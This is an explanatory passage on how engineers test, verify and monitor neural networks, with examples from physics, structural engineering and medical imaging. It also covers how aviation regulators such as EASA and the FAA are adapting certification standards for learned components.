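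In particle physics, researchers test many models on simulated collisions, where they know the right answers. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) argues that a classifier's individual decisions can stay opaque if its overall behaviour is well measured. For example, if a classifier catches 80% of the collisions of interest in simulation and finds 8,000 in real data, physicists would estimate that about 10,000 occurred, ignoring false alarms. But if it catches only 70% in the real detector, the correct estimate is about 11,400. The paper warns that a classifier may exploit quirks of the simulation and standard tests on simulated data may miss this. Physicists therefore also need to calibrate it on real measurements.

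### Tests that need no known answer

Finding the right answer for millions of test inputs can be impossible. Metamorphic tests avoid the problem by checking whether a known change to the input changes the output as it should. For the beam network, doubling the span must multiply the deflection by sixteen, and doubling the load must double it. These tests don't require measurements of the original or altered beam, so a thousand old designs can supply thousands of tests.

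The network's predictions are approximate, so the tester has to allow some tolerance. If each prediction may be off by 3%, the ratio for a doubled span can be anywhere from about 15.1 to 17.0. Suppose the network predicts 2.1 mm for a 3 m beam and 28 mm for a 6 m beam. The ratio is 13.3, so at least one prediction is outside the tolerance. If the 6 m prediction is right, the 3 m prediction should have been 1.75 mm, and if the 3 m prediction is right, the 6 m prediction should have been 33.6 mm. The tester can't tell from this which one is wrong, let alone which weights caused the error.

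Passing both tests is weak evidence on its own. A network that always predicts twice the true deflection would pass them, and so would one that always predicts zero. The tester needs measured deflections for at least a few beams to rule out such errors.

The relation itself can also fail. Doubling the load on the 6 m beam would raise its peak stress from 150 to 300 MPa, and one common grade of structural steel starts to yield at 275 MPa. A yielding beam sags more than the formula predicts, so a network trained on measurements of real beams might violate the relation and still be correct.

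For images, the relations are looser. Making a knee X-ray slightly brighter should hardly change the predicted probability of arthritis, but people have to decide how much brightening counts as slight. A network that returned 90% for every knee would also pass this test.

### Guarantees over a range of inputs

However many inputs an engineer tests, there are others in between. Formal verification of a network instead calculates limits on its output for every input in a chosen range. Consider a single node,

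a = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.7),

with x₁ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The sum inside the brackets is smallest when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.3, which gives −0.2. It is largest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.1, which gives 0.4. The node replaces negative sums with zero, so a lies between 0 and 0.4. If the network's output is a deflection of 10 + 5a mm, it must lie between 10 and 12 mm for all of these inputs.

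A program can repeat this layer by layer through a larger network, but the limits soon become too wide to be useful. Suppose two nodes both calculate max(0, x) and the network outputs the difference between them, which is always zero. The method treats the nodes as if they could vary separately, so when x lies between 0 and 1, it gives a range from −1 to 1, which contains the true output but doesn't show that it is always zero.

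Exact methods split the problem into cases according to whether each node's sum is positive or negative. Twenty nodes whose sign is undecided allow more than a million combinations, and 300 allow about 10⁹⁰. Good programs can rule out most of these early. But Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

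The program Reluplex could verify properties of networks with 300 nodes that gave collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the proofs took hours.

Later tools handle much larger networks, but usually over much smaller ranges of inputs. By 2022, an annual verification competition included a problem on an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but it covered only very small changes to the pixels of given images. The size of network that can be verified therefore depends on how many inputs it has and how widely they vary. The SAFARI-1 reactor network has only two inputs, so an engineer could divide their full range into small rectangles and calculate limits on the output for each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values,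 and halving the range of each would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ pieces.

The engineer also needs a property worth proving. For the beam network, that property could be that the deflection never falls when the load rises. For image classifiers, Kuwajima and colleagues suggest measuring how far an image can change before the network gives a wrong answer. The measurement starts from an image whose correct label is known, and the result applies only to images close to that one.

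### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Tests and proofs both cover a limited set of conditions, so developers can add a runtime monitor, a program that raises an alarm when an input doesn't resemble the training data. The simplest kind stores the range of each input in the training data. For SAFARI-1, it would raise an alarm whenever the control rods moved outside the 100 mm band in the historical records. But it would miss unusual combinations of inputs. If the beam network's training data included 12 m spans and loads of 40 kN/m, but never together, a 12 m beam carrying 40 kN/m would raise no alarm.

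Another kind of monitor uses the network's activations. Kuwajima and colleagues describe one that works without anyone knowing what the nodes mean. It records which nodes are active on the training data, then raises an alarm during operation when the pattern of active nodes is unlike any it has stored.

A monitor can also use the prediction's estimated uncertainty, which should grow outside the training range. However, Wu and colleagues found in earlier work that different methods of estimating a network's uncertainty gave different results on the same nuclear simulation data. Noisy data, gaps in the data, a poorly chosen network and the randomness of training all add to the uncertainty. Engineers can usually measure only their combined effect, so they can't identify the cause from the estimate.

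Monitors can miss many unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment published in 2018, Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant trained a network on one collection of small photographs and tested it on photographs from another. They set each monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of the familiar images. A monitor based only on the network's confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, and their improved version missed 4.3%. They had tuned the improved version on examples of unfamiliar images, which a developer may not have in advance.

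Even the better monitor would be hard to use if unfamiliar inputs were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 inputs were unfamiliar, the monitor would catch about 96 of them and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 53 would be real. An operator might soon start to ignore the alarms.

A model can also give a wrong answer on a familiar input. The hospital tag that misled the knee network was common in the training data, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not flag an X-ray for showing it. Monitors that check outputs can miss errors too, as when Pangu-Weather's atmosphere gradually cooled without triggering the hydrostatic warning.

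### Learned software in aircraft

Airborne software normally has to meet a standard called DO-178C, or ED-12C in Europe. The developers write down what the software must do, then link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, if the software must warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, an auditor can find the line of code that compares the height with 500 feet and the tests just above and below that threshold.

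Developers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. A branch that no test reaches may mean that a test is missing or that no requirement calls for that code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains why this measure fails for neural networks. Every node does its calculation for every input, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The weights also can't be linked to individual requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the standard the two bodies are drafting for learned components, identifies the same gap.

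The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", a set of planned checks meant to find and correct errors in the learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what EASA expects in its guidance.

| | Conventional software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | From each requirement to code and tests | From each model version back to its data and training runs |
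| Evidence of adequate testing | Tests of every requirement, and coverage of the code | Results on independent data that reflect operating conditions, and limits on the error for new data |
| Review of the inside | People read the code | Explanations suited to the use, with extra safety measures where insight is incomplete |

EASA accepts a record of how the developers produced a model in place of a line-by-line link to its requirements. An auditor could use this record to discover that a mislabelled batch of images went into a particular version, but couldn't trace a wrong output to the weight responsible, as they could trace an error in conventional software to a faulty line of code.

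Some of the new evidence is difficult to provide. The classical theory for bounding a model's error on new data gives no useful guarantee for many deep networks, as Grote and colleagues explain, so developers must rely heavily on testing. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA sets objectives but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Linking the intended operating conditions to the network also remains difficult.

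In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has handled machine learning case by case. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning accepts that traditional design assurance is not enough for these systems. In one early case, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company documented the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy its existing rules. The case was favourable because a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The function was at level D on a certification scale that runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety.

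The FAA also worries that the draft international standard focuses on the development process instead of the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them.

In early December 2026, neither the European rules nor the standard was finished. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses when Ryan (2026) reported on the proposal in September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft of its third guidance paper, which extends to systems that operate with little or no human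 involvement, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

The joint standard, ED-324, was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change in operation, and only up to level C. EASA's initial policy also excluded learned components at levels A and B. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a safety argument for a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway and is rated level A, the most critical level. ED-324 would not cover such a system.
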